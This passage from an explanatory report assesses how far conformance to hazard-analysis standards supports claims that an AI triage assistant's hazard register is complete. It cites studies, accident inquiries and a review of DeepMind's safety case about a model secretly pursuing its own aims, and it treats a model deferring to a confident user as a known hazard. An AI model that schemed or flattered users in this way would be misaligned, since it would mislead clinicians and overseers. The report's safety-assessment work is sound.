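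| Yardstick | Result for HAZOP | What the yardstick leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel team | 100% for hazards in only one of three studies; as low as 50% when the count included deviations and constant pitfalls | Anything that both teams missed |
| Other methods | 89% | Hazards that no method found, and those outside HAZOP's field |
| Accident reports | 71% | Hazards that had not yet caused an accident |

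The 89 per cent figure that Suokas called "coverage" is a share of only the hazards that somebody in the experiment had found and that HAZOP was meant to find. A supplier could quote it accurately and still mislead a hospital into thinking it was the share of all important hazards. The 71 per cent figure is closer to what the hospital wants to know, although accidents seldom reveal every hazard, even by the time a system is retired.

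Suokas traced many of the omissions to the methods themselves, which are more like rules of thumb than a procedure that leads every analyst to the same answer. The analysts also mattered, though in one of the case studies that Caseley and colleagues summarise, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysts missed over 40 per cent of the hazards of one subsystem. Checking who attended a study is therefore worthwhile, but their experience does not guarantee that the study was thorough.

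Suokas and Pyy (1988) ran a later test with more incidents in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a data bank, and listed the factors that had contributed to each event. They then judged which of these factors four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified if applied to the whole plant.

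The studies identified 55 per cent of hazards overall, with 66 per cent for the physical plant, 49 per cent for human actions, and 33 per cent for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The hazard of the nurse's note resembles an operator's mistaken belief, because the nurse wrongly believes that the assistant has independently confirmed a first impression.

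The 55 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Suokas and Pyy knew how each incident had happened, and hindsight may have made some factors look easier to find than they would have been beforehand. But their sample contained only incidents, and if engineers at those plants had already found and removed the more obvious hazards, the incidents would come disproportionately from those that were harder to find. The percentages also refer to contributing factors, and a team can list a hazard without listing everything that contributes to it.

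The most encouraging Finnish result for someone holding conformance documents is that a checklist for reviewing how analysts had done their work revealed deficiencies in their analysis. *The quality assessment of safety analysis* (Rouhiainen, 1990) presents the checklist. Several assessors applied it independently to the same analysis, and Rouhiainen compared the deficiencies they found with critical incidents and accidents. The hospital can therefore learn something from a process review about what is missing from the list. But an assessor who finds that nobody consulted the night staff still doesn't know how many hazards they would have added.

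### Two contractors working to one standard

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to compare two conforming hazard searches because the British Ministry of Defence had paid two contractors to develop competing designs for a piece of equipment on a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and the same safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours, and a Ministry assessor judged that both had exceeded the minimum safety requirement.

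Independent safety auditors matched the two hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. The second auditor did not see the first one's results.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 56 | 46 |

Halfway through, the second contractor had listed 59 per cent of the hazards that either had found. By the end, the two contractors had listed 87 and 89 per cent. Some of the hazards that only one contractor listed were surprisingly ordinary, such as excessive vibration in one log and inadequate ventilation in the other.

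Some differences between the lists were not omissions, because the two designs were not identical and a hazard in one might not exist in the other. The auditors also had to use judgement in matching entries, for instance when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other listed stress, poor training and poor manuals separately. But the comparison also makes the contractors' lists look more complete than they were, because a hazard that both missed doesn't appear in any of the totals. Researchers can estimate the number of such hazards from the overlap between two lists, and Caseley and colleagues conclude that finding 85 or 86 per cent early in a project may be a reasonable result.

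The contractors agreed less about how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared on both lists. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of the disagreement came from the designs, since one used more toxic materials, but a hospital that finds a hazard on a register should still check the rating beside it.

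### Rival methods on the same plant

Other researchers have had a second team analyse a plant with a different method. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes one such comparison, by Jamal and colleagues, at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experienced HAZOP practitioners analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide. They followed industry standards, produced 436 actions, and had their results independently reviewed. None of the actions dealt with the lack of a requirement for a gas supply valve to close when another unit shut down. This missing requirement later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

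An STPA team then analysed the same system from the original design information, without knowing about the fire. It anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions, with less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had. Leveson lists several other factors that the HAZOP team did not adequately consider, including missing logic in the automatic controls and operators' wrong assumptions about the automation.

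Leveson created STPA, so she is not a neutral source, though she does say that HAZOP also produced useful results. The bigger problem is that the plant chosen for the comparison had already had an accident that its HAZOP team failed to foresee. HAZOP was therefore certain to miss that hazard, and STPA could only do as well or better. A fairer comparison would include plants where STPA had been used first and had missed something. Still, the fertiliser plant is good evidence that a competent team can follow accepted practice and miss a serious hazard. As with the triage worksheet, the team missed the hazard because the design itself lacked the requirement, so there was no departure from the design to find.

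MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares HAZOP reviews of three oil and gas facilities with his preferred method, Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), in which the leader lists possible equipment failures and operator errors before the meeting. Experienced leaders ran the HAZOP reviews, which satisfied the companies that commissioned them. Across the three facilities, the HAZOP worksheets contained 822 causes of trouble and the PFFM worksheets contained 1,682.

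MacGregor counts causes rather than hazards, and a dozen causes may lead to the same burst vessel. The totals also include duplicates, so these numbers do not mean that HAZOP found half of the hazards. In the first facility, the HAZOP team found 96 per cent as many causes as PFFM on the first section of the plant and more than PFFM on the second, but only 39 and 20 per cent as many on the third and fourth. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired, short of time, or both. The HAZOP team also found five causes that nobody could have identified from the drawings, such as problems with where equipment stood and how often staff cleaned a pipe. Only people who worked there knew about them. These results are a reason to use a prepared list of ways that models fail in a hazard study of the triage assistant, and to include a nurse in the study.

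Other specialists disagree about how large the problem is. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies done after an incident commonly find that only half the important scenarios had been identified. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute is more optimistic about good teams, and describes two teams that each missed only 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios the other had found. It thinks companies miss scenarios mainly because they do not analyse unusual operations such as start-up and shutdown, a gap it reports in more than 80 per cent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited.

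Both views could be right. Two well-trained teams might agree almost perfectly about normal operation while neither considers a restart after a power cut. Similarly, a second team that checked the supplier's HAZOP might confirm nearly every entry and also omit a failure of the hospital's network at night.

### Three accidents and their lists

Three inquiries show in more detail how an accident can follow a hazard analysis. For each, the table records whether the organisation followed the prescribed process and whether the hazard was on its list.

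| Accident | Was the process followed? | Was the hazard listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod XV230, 2006 | Only on paper | Yes, but with far too low a probability |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | In large part, with poor updating | Yes, but with too low a severity |
| Williams Geismar, 2013 | The analysis was done, but not its follow-up | Yes, with a recommended remedy |

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had ignited on a hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a safety case for the Nimrod that was supposed to find such dangers. Its hazard log had an entry for fuel and hot pipes in that part of the aircraft. But the entry described a fuel leak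 as "improbable", meaning it would happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet, when the fleet was having about 40 leaks a year.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had handed over its work with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. The independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Leveson notes that the review found people had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features of its design. An officer who checked only for the existence of a safety case, a hazard log and an independent adviser would have found all three.

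The 737 MAX is a better example of misjudgement. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its functional hazard assessment, which resembles Task 208 in MIL-STD-882E, Boeing had considered MCAS activating when it should not. It rated the consequence in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

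Indonesian investigators of the first crash concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and nine foreign authorities, also found faults in Boeing's process. The certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design changed. But the assumption about pilots would have been wrong even if the documents had been complete and up to date. The triage supplier makes a similar assumption whenever it lists "nurse checks" as a safeguard without testing whether nurses do check on a busy night.

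At the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a heat exchanger burst in June 2013 and the fire killed two workers. The company had done the process hazard analysis that US law required. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, the analysis team had seen in 2006 that closed valves could cut the exchanger off from its pressure relief, and had recommended a remedy. The company marked the action complete without protecting the standby exchanger, which was the one that burst. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, still lists lack of follow-up among ten common misses in such analyses. The hospital should therefore check that actions marked complete have been carried out, for instance by opening a new patient's file to see whether the notes box is empty.

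In all three cases the hazard had some kind of entry, so none is a clear example of a hazard missed despite conformance. The fertiliser plant is a much better example, and the Chemical Safety Board's other investigations provide more.

### Hazards that never reached the list

US regulation has required process hazard analyses for certain processes since the early 1990s, but Kaszniak (2009), an investigator at the Board, argues in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* that companies' misuse of analysis techniques still leaves hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". In MacGregor's summary, the evidence covers 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent contributing fault was failure to identify a credible cause or scenario.

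Whether a conformance check would have caught these omissions depends on their source. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, reproduce a list of 17 sources, with examples from the Board's cases. Some are departures from good practice that an auditor with the right documents could find:

- At Formosa Plastics, the workplace safety regulator cited the company for leaving out key guide words for batch processes.
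- At BP's Texas City refinery, the analysis did not consider start-up and shutdown, and it ignored earlier incidents at the plant.
- Before a release of oleum, a form of concentrated sulphuric acid, an emergency power supply was missing from the drawings that the team used.

Other failures would be much harder for an auditor to catch. At a BP Amoco plant, the dangers of the chemical reaction were poorly understood or not understood at all. An auditor could have confirmed that the right specialists attended, applied every guide word and wrote down every answer, but the answers would still have been wrong. At Chevron's Richmond refinery, the analysis did not identify the form of corrosion that damaged a pipe. Wu and Lind classify this as a mistake in the analysis, so it was an error within the process, not a missing step.

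A supplier's search for AI hazards can fail in the same ways. If the supplier ignored published incidents involving its own model, the officer can find out by asking for the list of incidents it reviewed. But the documents will look just as good if they omit a tendency of the model that nobody in the field knows about yet.

### Why inquiries cannot give a success rate

These investigations leave out almost all of the successes of hazard analysis, because when a team finds a hazard and the company removes it, there is normally no accident to investigate. They therefore can't show whether hazard analysis usually fails.

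A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 plants each have 20 important hazards, and their teams find 95 per cent of them, so 19,000 hazards are found and 1,000 are missed. Suppose also that a missed hazard has a 2 per cent chance of causing a major accident in any year, while a found one has a 0.02 per cent chance because it has safeguards. The plants would then have about 20 accidents a year from missed hazards and 4 from found ones, so investigators would report a missed hazard in 84 per cent of their cases. If the teams had found only half of the hazards, the figure would be 99 per cent, so excellent teams would look nearly as bad as poor ones in accident inquiries.

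The difference would show in the number of accidents, 24 a year against about 202, but only to somebody who knew how many plants there were and how thoroughly each had searched for hazards. The Board's published cases don't include that information, and they cover only the incidents it selects for investigation. In a study of 68 of these incidents described by Primatech, only about 40 per cent had occurred in processes covered by the federal process safety rule. The other 60 per cent provide little evidence of how well the analyses that rule requires work.

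Companies could fill the gap by publishing their hazard studies, including those of plants that never had an accident. In *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, Turner (2018) says this seldom happens because the records are often highly confidential and consist largely of prose that is difficult to combine. Turner proposes removing the sensitive details and recording how long the team spends on each line, so that companies could pool the data. That would help researchers study why teams speed up towards the end of a review, but it would not show which hazards they missed.

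Even the makers of software that automates HAZOP have not run all their programs on the same set of cases, so Pasman and Rogers could compare them only superficially in *HAZOP*. They do report that reviewers judged only about 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios identified by one program, HAZID, to be correct and useful. A program like that can produce a long register that the hospital's staff would have to sort through.

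In studies of chemical plants and similar systems, competent teams using recognised methods found between about half and nine-tenths of the hazards in the set used to check their work. They scored higher when that set came from another analysis and lower when it came from real accidents. They were worse at finding hazards involving people, management and unusual operations than those involving equipment. A buyer should expect a conforming study to be useful but incomplete, and can't apply a precise percentage from a Finnish process plant in the 1980s to a triage desk.

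### Testing the methods on AI

Nothing comparable to the Finnish evaluations seems to exist for general-purpose models. Mylius (2025) comes close by applying STPA to a scenario from a published sketch of an AI safety case. The analysis found causes of harm that an unstructured discussion might miss, but it was a demonstration on one scenario and did not count how many items on an independent list it found or missed. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with HAZOP on a single system. Engineers can specify what a container-handling machine should do much more fully than they can for a model that answers questions about symptoms, so even a method that clearly performed better on the machine might not be better for the model.

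Researchers could test the methods on AI without waiting for accidents. They could choose a hazard that experiments have already established, such as a model deferring to a confident user, then collect registers that suppliers completed before those experiments were published and count how many listed the hazard. This would be a small version of what Suokas and Pyy did with 69 incidents, and it would avoid part of the selection problem because the hazard would come from an experiment instead of an accident.

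A supplier that finished its register before such experiments were published might have searched diligently and still missed the hazard. Once the results are public, the omission is harder to excuse, although neither the register nor the assistant has changed. The officer can ask the supplier which hazard it last added because of someone else's research, and when.

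## Deciding how much confidence in coverage a conformance claim earns

The hospital's safety officer has read all four documents and knows that competent teams using recognised methods often miss hazards, but still has to decide how much the documents should raise the hospital's confidence in the supplier's register. Safety engineers have long disagreed about how much weight such evidence deserves.

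### The argument over process evidence

The case for process evidence starts from the limits of testing. A critical failure in an airliner has to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers therefore need some reason, before testing, to believe that the system contains few faults, and part of that reason is how it was developed.

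Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a developer might use evidence of "a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, performed diligently" to support a claim that no important hazard is missing. A defender of the supplier's documents would add that a good search is the only evidence for such a claim, because nobody can observe an absence.

Standards also pass on lessons that no single team could learn alone. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, recall that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Laws that made captains and owners responsible did little good because neither knew how to prevent the explosions. Accidents fell sharply only after engineers worked out why boilers burst and regulators enforced standards based on that knowledge.

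Critics reply that for software nobody has measured the link between process and result. Rushby argues in *Scientific Certification* that certification by prescribed process has "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals". Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper, that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, "or even what that means". McDermid asks whether there is evidence that risk varies with the level of rigour a standard prescribes, and discusses evidence about the product as an alternative. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford compare software with a baby walker, which certifiers put through precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes.

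The dispute continues. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a 2025 thread on a system safety mailing list, one engineer asks for evidence that following a process leads to reliable code. Another points to the project histories of Praxis, a British software company. The reply is that such successes show that reliable code can be produced, which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone who follows the process will produce it.

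Aviation offers the best evidence in favour of process standards. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reported that investigators had not blamed software error for any crash in passenger service. The guidelines then in force, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for the most critical software. But Rushby concluded that nobody knew exactly how well the guidelines worked, or why. The safety record might be due as much to experienced companies, cautious design, thorough accident investigation and extensive testing that developers don't count towards compliance.

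He shows how much depends on the division of credit with a simple inequality:

P(failure) ≤ P(the software has a flaw) × P(failure if it has a flaw)

An assessor who took the failure rate to be one in a billion flight hours, and credited it entirely to the guidelines, would put the chance of a flaw at one in a billion. Rushby thought that known incidents pointed to a failure rate nearer one in 10 million, and that testing could plausibly have brought the failure rate given a flaw below one in 1,000. On those figures, the chance of a flaw under the guidelines might be about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher.

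Rushby also found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors, which matters more for hazard identification. The good record is therefore evidence that a strict process helps engineers build what the requirements specify, but much weaker evidence that it helps them notice what the requirements should have covered, which is the purpose of a hazard search. The two 737 MAX crashes, which came later, fit this pattern because the flight control function did what its designers had specified.

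Other engineers want both kinds of evidence. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises those who consider conformance sufficient even though there is no consensus on the standards, and those who write a safety case but ignore the body of knowledge that standards contain. Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Achieving Integrated Process and Product Safety Arguments*, address how to join the two in one argument. Joining them seems right, but an officer who does so still has to decide how much weight to give the process evidence. That depends on how often a supplier with a poor hazard search could have sent the same documents.

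### Process evidence for frontier AI

The boiler standards worked because engineers understood boilers by then, almost a century after the first explosions. Nobody understands general-purpose models that well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even developers often find it difficult to predict how models acquire new abilities and why they behave in certain ways. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave prescribed levels of rigour out of their method because technology changes too fast for past experience to show that such schemes are valid. The triage assistant has the added problem that its main component is a bought-in product, and *Software Safety Arguments* reports wide agreement that software safety standards deal inadequately with commercial off-the-shelf software.

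Developers' own safety frameworks are no substitute for such standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. All twelve scored 10 per cent or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. A company could therefore follow its framework fully without looking for hazards outside the familiar categories. The scores reflect only what the documents describe, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. At least one framework has since changed, as Anthropic published a new version in February 2026.

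AI can also make conformance documents less informative. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this no longer holds when AI can generate documents that look coherent without anyone having understood them. The same applies to a HAZOP worksheet. A supplier could have a language model fill in all 192 rows of the triage worksheet with specific, varied entries in a few hours.

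Evidence about the product also has gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers argue that such tests cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence about the process and the organisation, and note that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require more than product testing.

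### A rule for updating

The officer can treat conformance like the result of a medical test. First, "good coverage" needs a definition, say that the register contains at least 90 per cent of the assistant's important hazards. Anything less is poor. Next, the officer needs a starting confidence that coverage is good, expressed as odds, which are the chance that it is good divided by the chance that it is poor. A chance of 50 per cent is odds of 1, and 80 per cent is odds of 4. The rule is then:

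posterior odds = prior odds × P(conformance if coverage is good) / P(conformance if coverage is poor)

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the logarithm of the last fraction as one measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim. They credit this measure to the wartime codebreakers Good and Turing.

Suppose 200 suppliers, half with good coverage and half with poor, all apply for a conformance document. If 95 per cent of the good suppliers and 80 per cent of the poor ones get it, 95 of the 175 suppliers with the document have good coverage. A hospital that receives the document can then be about 54 per cent confident that the supplier's coverage is good, up from 50 per cent before.

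If an auditor checks much more thoroughly and only 30 per cent of the poor suppliers pass, the hospital's confidence after a pass rises to 95/125, or 76 per cent. The table adds an invented case in which AI-written paperwork lets nearly every poor supplier pass.

| Check | Good suppliers that pass | Poor suppliers that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
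| Ordinary conformance check | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Searching audit | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Ordinary check of AI-written paperwork | 95% | 94% | 50% | 45% |

How much a pass should raise confidence depends almost entirely on how often poor searches fail. If every good supplier passed the ordinary check, instead of 95 per cent of them, confidence after a pass would rise only from 54 to 56 per cent. An officer would therefore learn more by asking a certifier for examples of suppliers it turned down because of their hazard searches than by asking how carefully it treats good applicants.

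Nobody seems to have measured these pass rates for any of the five standards. A certifier could measure one by deleting some important entries from finished hazard studies and counting how many of its auditors notice. Until one does, the officer has to judge from what the auditor did. An auditor who only confirms that a register exists will pass most poor searches, while questioning the people who compiled it should reduce that number. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing whether someone who has to decide on a system's safety can explain the system, reason about it, predict what it will do, challenge the argument that it is safe, and revise their view. They drafted such tests but did not try them out. For the triage assistant, an auditor could ask the product manager to predict the rating when a nurse's note contradicts the symptoms, then enter such a note and check the prediction.

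Starting at even odds may also be too generous, since hazard studies in other industries often found well under 90 per cent of the hazards researchers checked for. If the officer starts at 20 per cent, a pass on the ordinary check raises that to 23 per cent, and a pass on the searching audit raises it to 44 per cent.

Applying the rule once for each of the four documents would overstate confidence, because the documents are not independent. A supplier that is good at paperwork will probably produce all four whatever the state of its register. Four independent passes on the ordinary check would raise confidence from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but these four should raise it by less. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when, even after seeing the first, we would be surprised to see it if the claim were false. A fourth conformance document from a company that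 already has three would not be surprising even if the claim were false, so it adds little.

### How seriously to take the numbers

Specialists disagree about whether to use probabilities in this way. The DeepMind reviewers made the same comparison as the rule, between how likely the evidence would be if each claim were true and if it were false. But they thought the probabilities too subjective to publish, and reported their judgements in words such as "moderate confirmation" and "weak confirmation". Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though they thought trying to do so could improve a safety case.

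*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example of harm involving verbal estimates and one involving numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

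The numbers are useful to the officer mainly for comparison. The officer can tell the hospital's board that an ordinary conformance check barely changes the likelihood that coverage is good under any plausible figures, whether poor suppliers pass 75 or 85 per cent of the time. But nobody should tell the board that this likelihood is 54 per cent.

### When a supplier fails

Failing the ordinary check lowers the officer's confidence from 50 to 20 per cent, a much larger change than a pass produces. Most suppliers pass, so a pass is weak evidence, but a supplier that cannot meet even an easy standard is probably careless in other ways. Conformance is therefore more useful for rejecting suppliers than for choosing between those that remain.

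How much a conformance failure should lower confidence in coverage depends on the reason for it. A missed risk assessment after a change of model is a good reason to doubt the register, while a missing training certificate for someone in accounts has little to do with hazards.

A failure can even be a good sign. Suppose 40 per cent of the good teams drop HAZOP for a method that suits AI better, such as STPA, and so fail a check against IEC 61882, while 80 per cent of the poor teams keep using HAZOP and pass. A pass would then lower the officer's confidence from 50 to 43 per cent, and a failure would raise it to 67 per cent. These figures are invented, and 40 per cent is probably too high, but an officer should hear why a supplier departed from a standard before counting the departure against the supplier.

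The hospital will seldom learn of a failed audit or assessment, because suppliers send the documents they have and don't mention the ones they failed to get. The officer should ask which audits and assessments the supplier has failed or abandoned in the past three years.

### Withholding known hazards

The officer can also measure coverage more directly by testing the register against hazards that the supplier's team has not been shown:

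1. The hospital's emergency doctors and an outside AI specialist list 20 important hazards of the assistant, using incident reports, published experiments and their own experience. They do this before seeing the register.
2. The supplier's team completes its search without seeing the list.
3. Someone who works for neither side compares the two lists, using rules agreed beforehand about what counts as a match.

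If the register contains 14 of the 20 hazards the doctors listed, the estimated coverage is 70 per cent. With so few hazards the estimate is rough, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. If the doctors had listed 100 hazards and the register had contained 70, the interval would be about 60 to 79 per cent, but few hospitals could produce a list that long.

Even the rough result can outweigh a good audit. A register containing 90 per cent of the important hazards would match exactly 14 out of 20 less than 1 per cent of the time, while one containing 70 per cent would do so 19 per cent of the time, making the result about 22 times as likely with the poorer register. If these are the only two possibilities, an officer who was 76 per cent confident after the searching audit should now be only 13 per cent confident that coverage is good.

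This check can only use hazards that somebody already knows about. A score of 14 out of 20 measures how well the team finds the kinds of hazard that doctors and researchers can list, and the team may do much worse with a kind that nobody has described. Safety tests for AI models have the same bias. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counts 170 benchmarks that deal with risks researchers had already verified and were monitoring, and only 2 that deal with behaviour nobody had foreseen.

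Known hazards are also becoming difficult to withhold. If the supplier's team asks a language model for ideas, and the model was trained on the incident reports the doctors used, the team may score 19 out of 20 without being any better at finding new hazards. The list should therefore include some hazards the hospital has never published, such as near misses from its own triage desk. The nurse's note would be a good choice if a nurse there had once reported something similar.

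### Comparing two teams

The other direct check uses two teams that search separately. Suppose the supplier's team lists 40 important hazards, a second team lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second team found 70 per cent of the first team's hazards (28 of 40). If it also found 70 per cent of the hazards the first team missed, its 35 are 70 per cent of the total, so the total is 35/0.7 = 50. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

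Together the two teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 hazards, or 94 per cent of the estimated 50. The supplier's team alone found 80 per cent. Chance could easily move the estimated total by four or five, but the more serious error comes from hazards that neither team can see. Suppose there are 20 of these. The two lists would be the same, so the calculation would still give 50, but the true total would be 70. The teams' joint coverage would then be 67 per cent and the supplier's 57 per cent.

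The withheld hazards cannot settle which figure is right, because 80 and 57 per cent both lie between 46 and 88.

Two teams looking for AI hazards are likely to share blind spots, because both will probably read the same published evaluations, study the same few incidents and perhaps consult the same model. If neither includes anyone who has watched a model give way to a confident user, both can miss the nurse's note. The calculation also assumes that the set of hazards stays the same. Changing the model removes some hazards and adds others, so both teams have to examine the same version of the assistant.

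The officer can reduce the overlap in what the teams know by choosing a second team with different backgrounds from the first. Nurses, a patient and an AI researcher would make a better second team than another group of software engineers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, first individually and then as a group, before comparing their analysis with the developer's.

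That review shows that a second search can find routes to harm that the first one missed. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was aware of its situation and as good at stealth as the most skilled humans. The reviewers, six people working about one day a week for three months, looked for counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both disasters required only access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary controls, with no stealth. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established its premise, and that unreliability could also cause severe harm. They could not estimate how many routes to harm both sides had missed, because DeepMind had not published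 a list of hazards to compare with theirs.

### Rewriting the supplier's claim

The supplier's draft safety case for the hospital contains this sentence: "The list of hazards is complete because we conform to IEC 61882, MIL-STD-882E, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001." Bloomfield and Rushby would separate it into a claim about something measured, which describes the evidence, and a claim about something useful, which interprets it. They use American warplanes in the Second World War to show the danger of confusing the two. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engine (1.11), but the engine was the better place for armour because planes with heavy engine damage had not returned. The supplier's register likewise contains only the hazards that its search could find.

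If both direct checks had given the results above, the supplier could replace its sentence with these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| We examined the current version of the assistant with a HAZOP study and answered all 192 prompts. | Worksheets, attendance lists | The team may not have recognised a hazard when a prompt came near it. |
| An independent certifier found that our AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. | Certificate, scope statement, audit findings | The auditor did not test the assistant. |
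| Our register contained 14 of 20 hazards that the hospital had withheld. | Both lists and the notes on matching | The true share could be as low as 46 per cent, and lower still for unfamiliar hazards. |
| We and a second team found 47 hazards, out of an estimated 50. | Both lists and the second team's membership | Both teams may have missed the same hazards. |

The revised claim omits the word "complete" because none of the evidence supports it. It also omits the signed statement about ISO/IEC 23894, which should stay out until the supplier can name the techniques it used and report the results. The supplier can restore the list of MIL-STD-882E tasks if it attaches the reports and states that the work did not cover the model.

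These changes affect the rest of the safety case, which relied on the register being complete. Bloomfield and Rushby note in their 2025 report that conditions such as completeness are often the main source of remaining doubt. They multiply confidence in an argument by confidence in its conditions. If the officer is 95 per cent confident that the listed hazards are under control, but only 76 per cent confident that the list is good enough, overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.76, or about 72 per cent. More work on the listed hazards could raise that to 76 per cent at most.

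The supplier therefore also needs to claim that the hospital has safeguards against hazards nobody has listed. The nurse could record a decision before seeing the rating, a doctor could review the waiting room every half hour, and the head of triage could have authority to switch off the assistant without asking anyone. None of these measures depends on knowing in advance how the model will fail.

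Besides the documents behind each claim, the hospital should request:

- the supplier's records of how it identified hazards, estimated their risks and turned them into safety requirements;
- a date on which the claims expire, and a list of events that would end them sooner, such as a change of model;
- a safety case for the underlying model, or the developer's written refusal to provide one, since Barrett and colleagues find that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available to customers;
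- the record of every hazard found after release, with the date, who found it, whether it was already on the register, and when the supplier told its customers.

The record of hazards found after release can be used to test coverage throughout the assistant's use. If 12 hazards are found in the first year and 9 of them were already on the register, estimated coverage is 75 per cent, with an interval of about 43 to 95 per cent that narrows as more cases arrive. The record favours obvious hazards, and a nurse who has come to trust the assistant may never report a patient it helped to send back to the waiting room wrongly. A long record may only mean that the supplier looks carefully. If the assistant has been in use at several hospitals for a year and the record is empty, the officer should telephone one of them and ask who is responsible for filling it in.

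## Using conformance under the EU AI Act

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, and in November 2026 the supplier adds a fifth item to its offer: "We conform to EN 18286, so the triage assistant is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act." The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. EN 18286 is a real standard, and the Act does attach a presumption of compliance to it, but only for certain duties. The officer needs to know whether the search for hazards is one of them.

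### How a standard acquires legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act works the same way. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. Requirement. The Act states a duty in general terms, such as running a risk management system.
2. Request. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support that duty. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
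3. Drafting. JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, writes the text. The draft goes out for public enquiry, and the national members then vote on it.
4. Review. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request.
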